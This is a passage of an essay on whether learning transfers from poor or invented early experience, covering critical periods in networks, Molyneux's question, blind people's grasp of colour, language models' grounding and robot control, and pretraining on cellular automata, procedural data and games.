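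But neural networks can show critical periods even without the biochemistry. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks trained to classify images that were blurred for the first part of training. If the blur lasted too long, the networks remained less accurate even after long training on sharp images. This also happened when the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the weights, stayed constant, so a gradual reduction in that rate can't explain the effect.

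*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reproduces something like a lazy eye. The researchers cut each picture into left and right halves, fed them into separate pathways of one network, and blurred only the right half early in training. Even after another 180 passes through the data without the blur, the weak pathway could remain little used, as with a child's lazy eye. The effect was clearer in networks with more layers. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and traces them to the number of layers and the structure of the data.

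The kind of early experience strongly affects later recovery. In the 2017 experiments, networks that first trained on upside-down pictures recovered completely once the pictures were the right way up. Pure noise did less lasting damage than blur, much as kittens raised in the dark can keep their critical period open for longer than kittens raised in the light. The damage seems greatest when early input has enough structure to learn from but lacks the fine detail the network needs later. If so, the frictionless world might do little permanent harm if its pictures were sharp, since its blocks and edges would look much like ours and only their motion would be wrong. That is a guess, though, because these networks classified still pictures and never had to predict or control anything.

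Poor early input can even help. Newborn babies see blurrily and with little colour, and *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) argues that starting this way makes vision more robust in both people and machines. This is consistent with the blur experiments, which measured accuracy on sharp pictures and found harm when the blur went on too long. A simulator's designers therefore can't assume that more detail from the first day is always better.

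A critical period is also less final in a network than in a cat, because developers can retrain the network from scratch. Retraining is expensive, and they would first have to notice that something was missing.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688 William Molyneux, a Dublin lawyer, asked the philosopher John Locke whether a man born blind, who had learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he gained his sight. Molyneux and Locke both thought not. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* notes that George Berkeley went further, holding that what the man saw would be an entirely new set of ideas with no connection to touch. Molyneux's question is about zero-shot transfer between senses, in a world whose laws stay the same.

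Held, who had built the kittens' carousel, worked on a test of it almost 50 years later with Pawan Sinha and others. Sinha's Project Prakash finds and treats blind children in India, many of whom have curable conditions that doctors in richer countries would have treated in infancy. Five of the patients, aged 8 to 17, were suitable for the test. They had been blind from birth, four with cataracts and one with clouded corneas, and could at most tell light from dark and the direction of a bright light.

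Within 48 hours of the operation on the first eye, the researchers gave the patients a matching task with 20 pairs of large toy shapes. A patient felt or saw one shape and then had to pick it out from two. Patients were right 98% of the time when they felt both the sample and the choices, and 92% when they saw both, so they could see the shapes well enough to tell them apart. When they felt the sample and had to find it by sight, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

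The researchers later retested three of them with new shapes, and all three had improved significantly. One had improved after five days and another after seven, with no training beyond ordinary life. The third was retested almost five months later. The team took this to mean that the answer to Molyneux's question is probably no, but that people learn the connection between sight and touch very quickly.

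The philosopher John Schwenkler disputes the first part. As *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux’s Question Empirically* explains, he argues that the patients may not yet have seen the toys as solid shapes. They could have matched one view to another by counting lines, but this wouldn't have helped them match a view to something they had felt. If so, they failed because their vision was still immature, and the test can't show whether a person with fully working sight would have needed to learn the connection between sight and touch. Held's team considered a similar explanation for the improvement, but thought it unlikely because other newly sighted patients took many months to learn to pick out the objects in a scene.

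Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024) avoided this difficulty in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, since a day or so in the dark doesn't harm a chick's eyes. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent at least 24 hours with either smooth or bumpy cubes. Then they saw light for the first time, in an arena with one cube of each kind behind a mesh. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached a cube. Those that had lived with smooth cubes spent 61% of their choosing time near the smooth one, while those that had lived with bumpy cubes spent 45% of theirs there. The groups already differed in the first minute.

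Some knowledge can therefore pass from touch to sight without practice, at least in chicks. The effect is modest, and the chicks only had to tell smooth from bumpy, which is easier than telling a cube from a sphere. Evolution also had a long time to match a chick's eyes to its skin. A program that receives a new camera has no such evolved match, so it may be more like the patients in India, who failed at first but learned within days.

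### What people born blind know about colour

People who never gain sight are a different kind of test, because they can't learn about colour by touch. Locke thought that explaining colour to them wouldn't help much either. Findings from the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University suggest that blind people are more likely to lack particular facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, than a deeper understanding of colour. Bedny, quoted by the National Eye Institute (2021), says people commonly assume that a blind person could memorise such facts but would miss the deeper understanding.

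*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) summarises the main experiment, in which Judy Kim, Bedny and others questioned 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while practically all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books. The two groups also made similar judgements about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as green gems that supply power, which nobody could have memorised. Their explanations were similar too, with about half of each group, for example, attributing the colours of things like stop signs to convention.

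An earlier experiment suggests that blind people learn such things by reasoning from the kind of animal. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Somebody who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black. If the blind participants had mainly remembered what others told them, colour should have been their best category, because the sighted participants found it by far the easiest to put into words.

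Reasoning of this kind leaves gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows. It also cites an experiment in which most blind people could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

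Blind people might understand colours by translating them into other senses, as Mitchell thought Keller did. Locke wrote of a blind man who decided that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-scanning experiment that counts against this as a general explanation. When people judged how similar two colours were, brain activity reflected the similarity in part of the visual cortex in sighted participants, but in language-related areas in blind ones. For words such as "flash" and "sparkle", *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found no especially large differences between the two groups anywhere in the cortex.

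In 2025, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to guess how many colours various objects have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). Everyone guessed that a fairy tale book has more colours than an instruction manual. Sighted people tended to mention books they owned, whereas one blind participant reasoned that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. The blind participants' estimates correlated with those of a sighted comparison group at 0.59 on average, not far below the 0.72 for other sighted people.

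Language therefore seems to convey a lot about how colours are distributed in the world and why, but less about which colour a particular thing is. The program from the frictionless world might similarly learn from books that pushed objects slow down and that rough surfaces slow them more, yet be poor at judging how hard to push a particular cup. But the blind participants, like Keller, also had physical experience to reason from. A text-only version of GPT-4, which had none, gave estimates that correlated with theirs at about 0.5.

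## Tests of what language models learn without a body

The text-only version of GPT-4 that estimated the number of colours in a book had learned about colour only from people's writing. Some researchers doubt that such learning gives a model much understanding. The mathematician David Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, argues that language models don't understand even the phrase "real world", because they have no senses and their training text describes "vast numbers of alternate worlds". But he expects virtual reality or videos of people at work to provide much of the training that robots need in order to move, so he isn't defending the claim that superintelligence could only arise in the physical world.

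The point about alternate worlds seems weak for physics, because most invented worlds have the same physics as the real one. A dropped glass breaks in a detective novel just as it does in an accident report. A model that learned only what all these worlds have in common would still learn a lot of everyday physics, though it might not learn whether a particular detective was real.

The tests below can show how much human writing conveys about the physical world. Even perfect scores wouldn't show that a mind can do without contact with that world, because the writing gives a model indirect contact with it. If Mumford is right, models should do worst on questions about whatever depends most on senses and muscles, and should be almost unable to control a robot.

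### Comparing a model's concepts with a person's

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare these lists with people's judgements, even though none of the numbers matches anything in a person's head. They measure the distance between every pair of words in the model, do the same for people's judgements, and check how well the two sets of distances correlate. For example, if people judge orange to be closer to red than to blue, the model's list for "orange" should also be closer to its list for "red".

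In an early test in 2021, Mostafa Abdou, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and others found that distances between colour words in models trained on text partly matched distances between the colours as people see them. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2022 Roma Patel and Pavlick tested whether models could connect direction words to something new, small grids typed out as text. They showed GPT-3 a few grids with the correct word for each. From examples of "left", GPT-3 could often work out how to use "right", but smaller models struggled.

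Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole grid world, so that every direction word pointed somewhere new but the words kept their relations to one another. GPT-3 did better with the rotated words than with words assigned at random, so it was probably using the relations and not just repeating familiar pairings. Adapting to the rotation is much like learning a rearranged set of buttons from a few presses. But the grids were written as text, so GPT-3 never had to find "left" in a camera image.

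### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader comparison, which covers about 4,442 English words and uses two existing collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to picture they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what each word stands for through six senses (the usual five, plus sensations from inside the body) and through movements of five parts of the body, such as the hands and torso.

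The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini. When they asked ChatGPT how much it experienced something by smelling, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings experience that thing by smelling instead.

The models generally agreed most with people on qualities that don't involve a particular sense or movement. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm movements, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words in the same order.

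People also disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model matched individual people about as well as those people matched each other. Across four models and seven non-sensory qualities, the models did this well in 16 of 28 comparisons, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

GPT-4 achieved all six of those successes. For touch, and for movements of the hands and arms, its answers agreed with individual people's answers more than those people's answers agreed with one another. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, at least for the best model tested.

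Xu and colleagues also compared words across all the senses together, and then across all the movements together. Pasta and roses both have a noticeable smell, for example, but people think of pasta as more like noodles because the two also look and taste alike. The OpenAI models arranged words by their sensory qualities almost as well as by their non-sensory ones, but did far worse with movement. The Google models were about equally poor at senses and movement. The overall decline from non-sensory qualities to senses to movement therefore combines results from models with different weaknesses.

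GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. The newer models' agreement with people tended to improve most for qualities that are closely linked to sight in human ratings. The strength of that link explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% for Gemini over PaLM. Images may have helped with touch too, since roughness is often visible. However, GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of that training.

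They offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may write less about movement, or knowledge of it may depend more on having a body. If the first is right, the gap is like blind people's uncertainty about the colour of bananas, and writing down the missing facts could fill it. GPT-4's success with hands and arms suggests that the first explanation accounts for at least part of the gap.

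These ratings also test a model's knowledge of people better than its knowledge of objects. Perfect ratings would not show that a model can dig, and a model that misjudges how much gardeners use their torsos might still know how a spade behaves in wet clay.

### The convergence hypothesis

Other researchers compare models with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises as the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things, as images and text would be two kinds of shadow of the same world. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained only on text should represent the world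 in much the same way as one trained only on images.

Suppose researchers give 1,000 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then find each item's ten nearest neighbours within its model. If the neighbours of a beagle picture are pictures of other dogs, and the neighbours of its caption are the captions of those same pictures, the two models represent the beagle similarly. By chance, the two lists of neighbours would overlap by 10/999, or about 1%, on average.

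Other measures use all the distances at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that model size alone can inflate these scores. The score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is how many numbers the model uses for each item and n is the number of items. Larger models tend to use more numbers per item, so they can look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

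Deeper models also have more chances to match by luck. A network processes its input in layers, each with its own set of distances, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that the beagle might get the caption for a bridge, and repeating the comparison many times. They then counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs usually produced. After this correction, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. A language model and a vision model may therefore both place beagles near other dogs without arranging all items in the same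 way.

Even this agreement depends on how finely it is measured. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) argues that models share only coarse structure, because the overlap between their nearest neighbours collapses on larger sets of items. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the overlap collapses at least partly because the number of neighbours stays fixed as the set grows. The ten nearest neighbours of a beagle picture may be any dogs in a set of 1,000 pictures but all beagles lying on sofas in a set of a million, where it is much harder for models to agree on the same ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that the competing views partly reflect different standards of agreement. They also find that the training procedure and objective affect which standards independently trained models reliably meet.

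Researchers have also reached no consensus about what the models are converging on, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation, and that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that two models represent the same reality. Models could also agree because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the models all learned from human choices about what is worth noticing.

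At best, the hypothesis supports transfer between different senses in the same world. A model trained in the frictionless world should converge on that world's patterns, including blocks that never stop. Comparisons of still pictures might not reveal the difference. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the question to models that predict the results of actions, where a difference in friction would matter, but describes this extension as largely unexplored.

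### Models that can see

Current leading models learn from images as well as text. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on language models that control robots, still calls systems such as Claude "LLMs" but notes that they now work with other kinds of data too. The successes of these models therefore don't show what text alone can teach, and a lack of images in training doesn't explain their failures.

Language models now answer written questions about everyday situations almost as well as ordinary people do. SimpleBench is a text-only test with more than 200 questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and the model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. The test's website has since crossed out its claim that people outperform every model.

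Seeing is harder for language models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and closely related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with picture questions than with text questions.

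The 73% depends partly on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They started with questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the figure doesn't measure how often models err in ordinary use. Only 16 of the 544 questions come under common sense and physical reasoning, which includes gravity and whether hidden objects still exist. That may be because simple questions of this kind that models got wrong were already hard to find.

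More demanding visual tests produce far lower scores. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 problems that a person would solve by looking back and forth many times, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and failed every problem in 11 of the 17 tasks. That was before GPT-6, but *HumanSightBench* (November 2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and still finds weak spots. The best score by any model was 45.3% on recognising the content of text in images and 50.0% on visual reasoning.

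These failures don't fit Mumford's explanation very well. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs may know what steam is, why coffee gives it off and how to avoid a burn. It resembles the newly sighted patients in India in this respect. It seems to fail more because it has trouble getting information out of a picture than because it lacks a concept of the real world.

### Models that control a robot

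Giving a model a body is a more direct test of Mumford's view. In 2022 Google's SayCan system used a language model only as a planner. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with finding a rag, but other software had to move the arm (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In 2026 Anthropic reported that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller. Scores on robot tests therefore depend heavily on how researchers connect the model to the robot.

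GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could often specify the exact positions for a robot's gripper. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and got a remarkably good painting on the fifth attempt.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test, in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice runs and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Only the notes and code it wrote carried over to the test. Because the models had this very brief practice, the test did not measure zero-shot transfer.

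GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes made it into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

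Never having handled cloth may not explain the models' poor results on laundry, though the pattern resembles the one in Xu and colleagues' ratings, where movement was the weakest area. Cloth is difficult for robots in general, and models built specifically for robots don't have a clear advantage. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis by a company that evaluates robot models, ranks general language models first and second on its index, ahead of every dedicated robot-control system.

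A simulated humanoid also acts in an artificial world. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 量子位, describes tests on physical robots. The robotics company XDOF had models control two-armed robots in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Models had failed at the shirt task in all 143 earlier attempts.

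In May, Mumford had written that robots couldn't yet fold sheets and clothes, and that he didn't think the kind of computation language models do was suited to such problems. Spreading out a shirt is easier than folding one, and a 41% success rate is far below what a person would manage. Still, one would expect a system with no grasp of the real world to do much worse. It is unknown how much of this ability the models learned from text rather than from pictures or robot recordings.

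They are also slow. Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to plan its next movement, which is far too slow for most robot tasks.

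## Experiments that train models in invented worlds and test them elsewhere

Researchers can trace where an ability came from more easily in small experiments than in the leading models, because they choose everything a model sees in its first world before moving it to another. The worlds are extremely simple, and most of the tests use text or pictures rather than anything physical. But the experiments are a fairly direct test of the claim that transfer fails, because they compare a model trained in an invented world with a similar one that was not.

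### Learning from cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to the same rule. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, every cell is either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A row of three live cells therefore becomes a column of three at the next step, then a row again. This world has space, time and a law, but nothing in it resembles a cup or a kitchen.

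Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used such worlds for synthetic pretraining. They made each rule by filling a small neural network with random numbers. The network took the states of a cell and its neighbours as input and set the cell's next state to one of ten possibilities. They started a 12-by-12 grid in a random state, ran the rule, and wrote out each grid as 36 tokens, one for each two-by-two block of cells. (A token is one item in the sequence that a model reads, which in text is usually a word or part of one.) A full sequence held about 50 successive grids, and a language model learned to predict each next token. Every sequence had its own rule, so the model couldn't get far by memorising rules and had to work out each one from the earlier grids and apply it to the later ones.

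After 164 million tokens of this, they replaced the layers that convert tokens into numbers and back, because the automaton's symbols don't correspond to anything in English. Then they trained the whole model in the usual way on web text, mathematical web pages or computer code. The models had 400 million to 3 billion weights, and this second stage used 4 to 98 billion tokens.

Lee and colleagues measured the results mainly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. Training first on automata lowered perplexity by 4% to 6% in the main comparisons, and the models matched the final score of models trained from scratch 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, measured in tokens. It also helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The effect on reasoning varied more. The share of school mathematics problems that a model solved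 at least once in 32 tries rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, while the share of a mixed set of reasoning tasks solved in four tries rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

The best kind of automaton depended on what the model had to learn next. The researchers measured each automaton's complexity by how far a standard compression program could shrink its output. Models learning web text benefited most from complex automata, whose output shrank to no less than half its size, while models learning code benefited most from simpler ones, whose output shrank to 30% to 40%. The best automata roughly matched the material in complexity, since the web text shrank to 60% to 70% of its size and the code to 32%. Automata with two cell states also kept helping as the researchers added more data, whereas the benefit from those with 10 or 15 states levelled off. These results count against any version of the rich-simulation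 claim that treats detail as good in itself, because a richer world was not always better to learn in.

### What the first world leaves in a network

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) compared automata with other sources of such data, including sequences of correctly nested brackets and lists from which the model had to remove duplicates. They then gave very small models a retrieval task, in which the model sees 30 labelled items and has to produce the one with a given label. Models trained from scratch got about 10% right, while those first trained on brackets got 98%. On a form of addition, training on an automaton helped more than training on brackets. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the most helpful data, so it had come from the patterns and not just from seeing those symbols.

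Larger models trained first on about 2 million tokens of rule-generated data needed only 55% of the usual web text to reach the same prediction loss on it. The figure was 67% for code and 86% for mathematics, after about 10 million tokens of rule-generated data.

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested which layers of a network hold the useful part of what it learns. Language models consist mainly of attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a sequence, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The researchers trained tiny models to copy sequences, kept some of the layers, reset the others to random values, and trained the resulting models on the retrieval task. Models that kept all their layers scored 18.8%, while models that kept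 only their attention layers scored 99.0%, because what the other layers had learned from copying interfered with the new task.

A program that leaves the frictionless world might similarly carry a useful ability and a harmful habit in different parts of its network. If its developers could locate both, they could keep the ability and erase the habit. Shinnick and colleagues also joined the attention layers of a model that had learned to remove duplicates to the feed-forward layers of one that had learned an automaton. The combined model did well on retrieval, sorting and two kinds of addition, while each original model did badly on at least one of these tasks.

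Studies disagree, though, about which layers carry the benefit. Lee and colleagues found that for ordinary text, most of it came from the attention layers, and keeping the feed-forward layers did harm. Jiang and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers were more useful for text and the attention layers for code.

Shinnick and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys any pattern but keeps the overall spread of values. This removed much of the benefit for retrieval and addition, but more of it survived for sorting and predicting text. That suggests some of the apparent transfer was only an adjustment to the size of the weights.

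### Doubts about the size of the effect

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, found that such an adjustment could account for a whole result. They repeated one of the automaton experiments with a model of 400 million weights and at first got a similar improvement in perplexity, 5.4%. Then they shrank the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training to about a fiftieth of their size, changing nothing else. The model not trained on automata improved by 9.0%, and training on automata no longer made any difference. Lee and colleagues had tried one alternative starting point, and training on automata gave better results, but a single comparison can't rule out a better starting point.

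Some of the effect survived when Stern and colleagues chose the best starting point for each method. Training first on either automata or brackets still helped models that were then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, which is comparable to the amount of language a person may learn from. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. When the first stage and the text training had to share a fixed amount of computing, the first stage never improved the prediction of text, and even training repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens worked better.

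That result is discouraging for anyone who wants to build cheaper language models. It matters less for the question of transfer, because nobody would expect an hour of training on automata to teach a model more English than an hour of training on English. The benefit that remains at small training budgets still suggests that a model can learn something useful in a world without words and apply it to language.

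Other experiments suggest that what transfers may be quite narrow. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained small models on artificial grammars, automata, piano music or protein sequences, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these models needed about 60% of the usual number of tokens to reach the same prediction loss. But their scores on tests of grammar, comprehension and knowledge barely changed, and starting with English Wikipedia lowered the loss far more. Starting with sequences of random numbers also lowered it slightly. Random numbers contain no pattern to learn, so that part of the gain must have come from putting the weights into a better state for training.

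The largest test so far is more encouraging. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens. Training on brackets first raised the average score on ten tests of comprehension, science, common sense and word prediction by 1.2 and 1.6 points for two 3-billion-weight models at the end of training, and by 1.0 point for the 7-billion-weight model. In their smaller runs, adding the same number of steps on ordinary text instead made little difference.

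Yamaguchi and colleagues found no reliable improvement in their models' grammar, but the models improved more consistently at retrieving words from much earlier in a text. Earlier researchers had suggested that brackets teach a model something like grammar, since both involve nesting. Matching a bracket also requires looking back to an earlier symbol. Automata helped about as much as brackets, and they too require looking back, because a model needs the previous grid to predict the next one.

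Training models to remove duplicates, in contrast, lowered their scores by 7.2 points on average. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest this is because the task requires a model to remember which symbols have appeared but not where. However, Jiang and colleagues had counted the same task among their most helpful. Training in an invented world can evidently help or harm a model, and researchers can't yet predict which from a description of that world.

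Stern and colleagues point out that Yamaguchi's team didn't vary the starting weights either, so Stern's objection may apply to these gains too. In the Stern team's largest run, with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens, automata and brackets gave no advantage on a broad set of tests. It is unclear whether the two teams' results differ because of the size of the models, the choice of tests or the starting weights.

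### Models that have never seen human data

All the language models so far still needed training on human text before they could do anything useful with it. A model can learn from an automaton to look back for a pattern, but not that "wet" goes with "water". Nearly all of the models' ability with language might therefore come from the text, with the invented world only speeding up the learning.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that uses no training text. Two networks start with random weights. One writes short computer programs in a language with eight basic instructions, and the other learns to predict what the programs print, one byte at a time. The program-writer gets a reward when its output would push the predictor's weights along the same line as their recent movement. Pure noise earns little reward because it pushes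 the weights in no consistent direction. Output that the predictor has already mastered also earns little. By round 512, the program-writer had found a program that prints the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). Generating programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find one.

The researchers then tested the predictor on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, with no further training. Its predictions improved steadily as they used more computing power on the invented programs. It improved much more slowly when trained on randomly chosen programs, without the program-writer. Training on artificial grammars worked better for text and code but worse for images, music and speech, so how well an invented world prepares a model can depend on where the model is tested.

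The predictor could also learn a new rule from examples, without having been trained on the task. When the researchers showed it pairs of numbers with their sums, it first guessed common bytes and then copied earlier ones. After about four examples it began to get the low-order binary digits of the sum right, and by eight it was getting the high-order ones right too.

This is zero-shot transfer from an invented world to real-world data, and it counts against any version of the failed-transfer claim on which nothing useful can carry over. But these models had fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers chose the training settings using scores on text and DNA, so a little information about the real world got into the training. A model can also get better at predicting the bytes of an English sentence without learning what any word means, for example by using the fact that phrases repeat.

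A more practical example is TabPFN, a program that fills in a missing column in a table, such as whether each patient has a disease or what each house will sell for. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained it on millions of invented tables. To make each table, they generated a random network of causes and effects, fed random numbers through it, and used some of the results as columns. TabPFN was given some complete rows and predicted the missing entries in others. It handles real tables the same way, without any change to its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it beat the best earlier methods, and in one comparison it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of them tuned for four hours.

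TabPFN was trained without any data on real houses or patients, yet it did better than methods that learned only from the real table. But it has no information about houses until it is given the complete rows, so this is very fast learning rather than zero-shot transfer. Its success is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because real tables are not a random selection from all possible ones. As with domain randomisation, success depends on the invented examples covering what the real ones contain, and the designers knew a good deal about real tables when they invented the training tables.

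### From games to mathematics

A model trained only on games couldn't read a mathematics question. Researchers who want to know whether playing games makes a model better at mathematics therefore start with one already trained on a large amount of human text, then train it on games by reinforcement learning.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used two games to train a 7-billion-weight model that accepts images. In Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves for a snake on a 10-by-10 board. In the other game, it had to decide whether an object had been rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. After it trained on both, its average score rose from 44.8% to 57.1% on geometry, from 47.7% to 50.6% on three broader mathematics tests, and from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic questions about pictures of blocks. Its total score on seven Atari games it hadn't trained on nearly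 doubled, although it got worse at one of them, Breakout.

Other researchers had reported that language models could improve at mathematics even when their rewards were random, so Xie and colleagues checked for this. Training on Snake with random answers marked as correct produced almost no overall gain. When they trained the model to imitate correct moves rather than learn by trial and error, its scores fell well below where they had started, to 32.1% in geometry and 38.0% in mathematics. The same game and data could therefore help or harm, depending on the training method.

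The model also learned from hints in its instructions, written by another language model, GPT-4o. One hint was to find the nearest apple by "calculating Manhattan distances", which means counting squares along the rows and columns. With the hints, the model trained on Snake alone scored 49.4% on the broader mathematics tests. Without them it scored 48.0%, hardly better than the 47.7% it scored before training. Its scores on geometry and the block pictures still improved without the hints, so the game probably taught it more about space than about mathematics in general.

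*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 4-billion-weight model by having it play against itself at noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a negotiation game. Its average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics and science, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4%, while training on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues found examples of the model using the same methods in mathematics as in the games, such as checking possible cases one at a time or working out the expected value of a choice.

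Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, point out that a model can also win at poker by learning that a king beats a queen, which is useless anywhere else. They therefore changed how much the model learns from each game. If A measures how much better the result was than expected, they replaced it with

A × φ + 0.2 × ψ.

Here φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the model's reasoning was, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning got deeper or shallower as the game went on. A win counts in full if the model used general reasoning, but for little if it used a trick specific to poker.

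Scores on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose from 10% to 20% on the 2024 problems and from 3.3% to 13.3% on the 2025 problems. Each set has 30 problems, so each gain is three problems. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL, the trained model scored 45% on another contest, below the untrained model's 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on the same contest. Results on such short tests clearly vary a lot between runs and set-ups. Feng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge φ and ψ, so the rewards for reasoning depended on a model trained on human writing.

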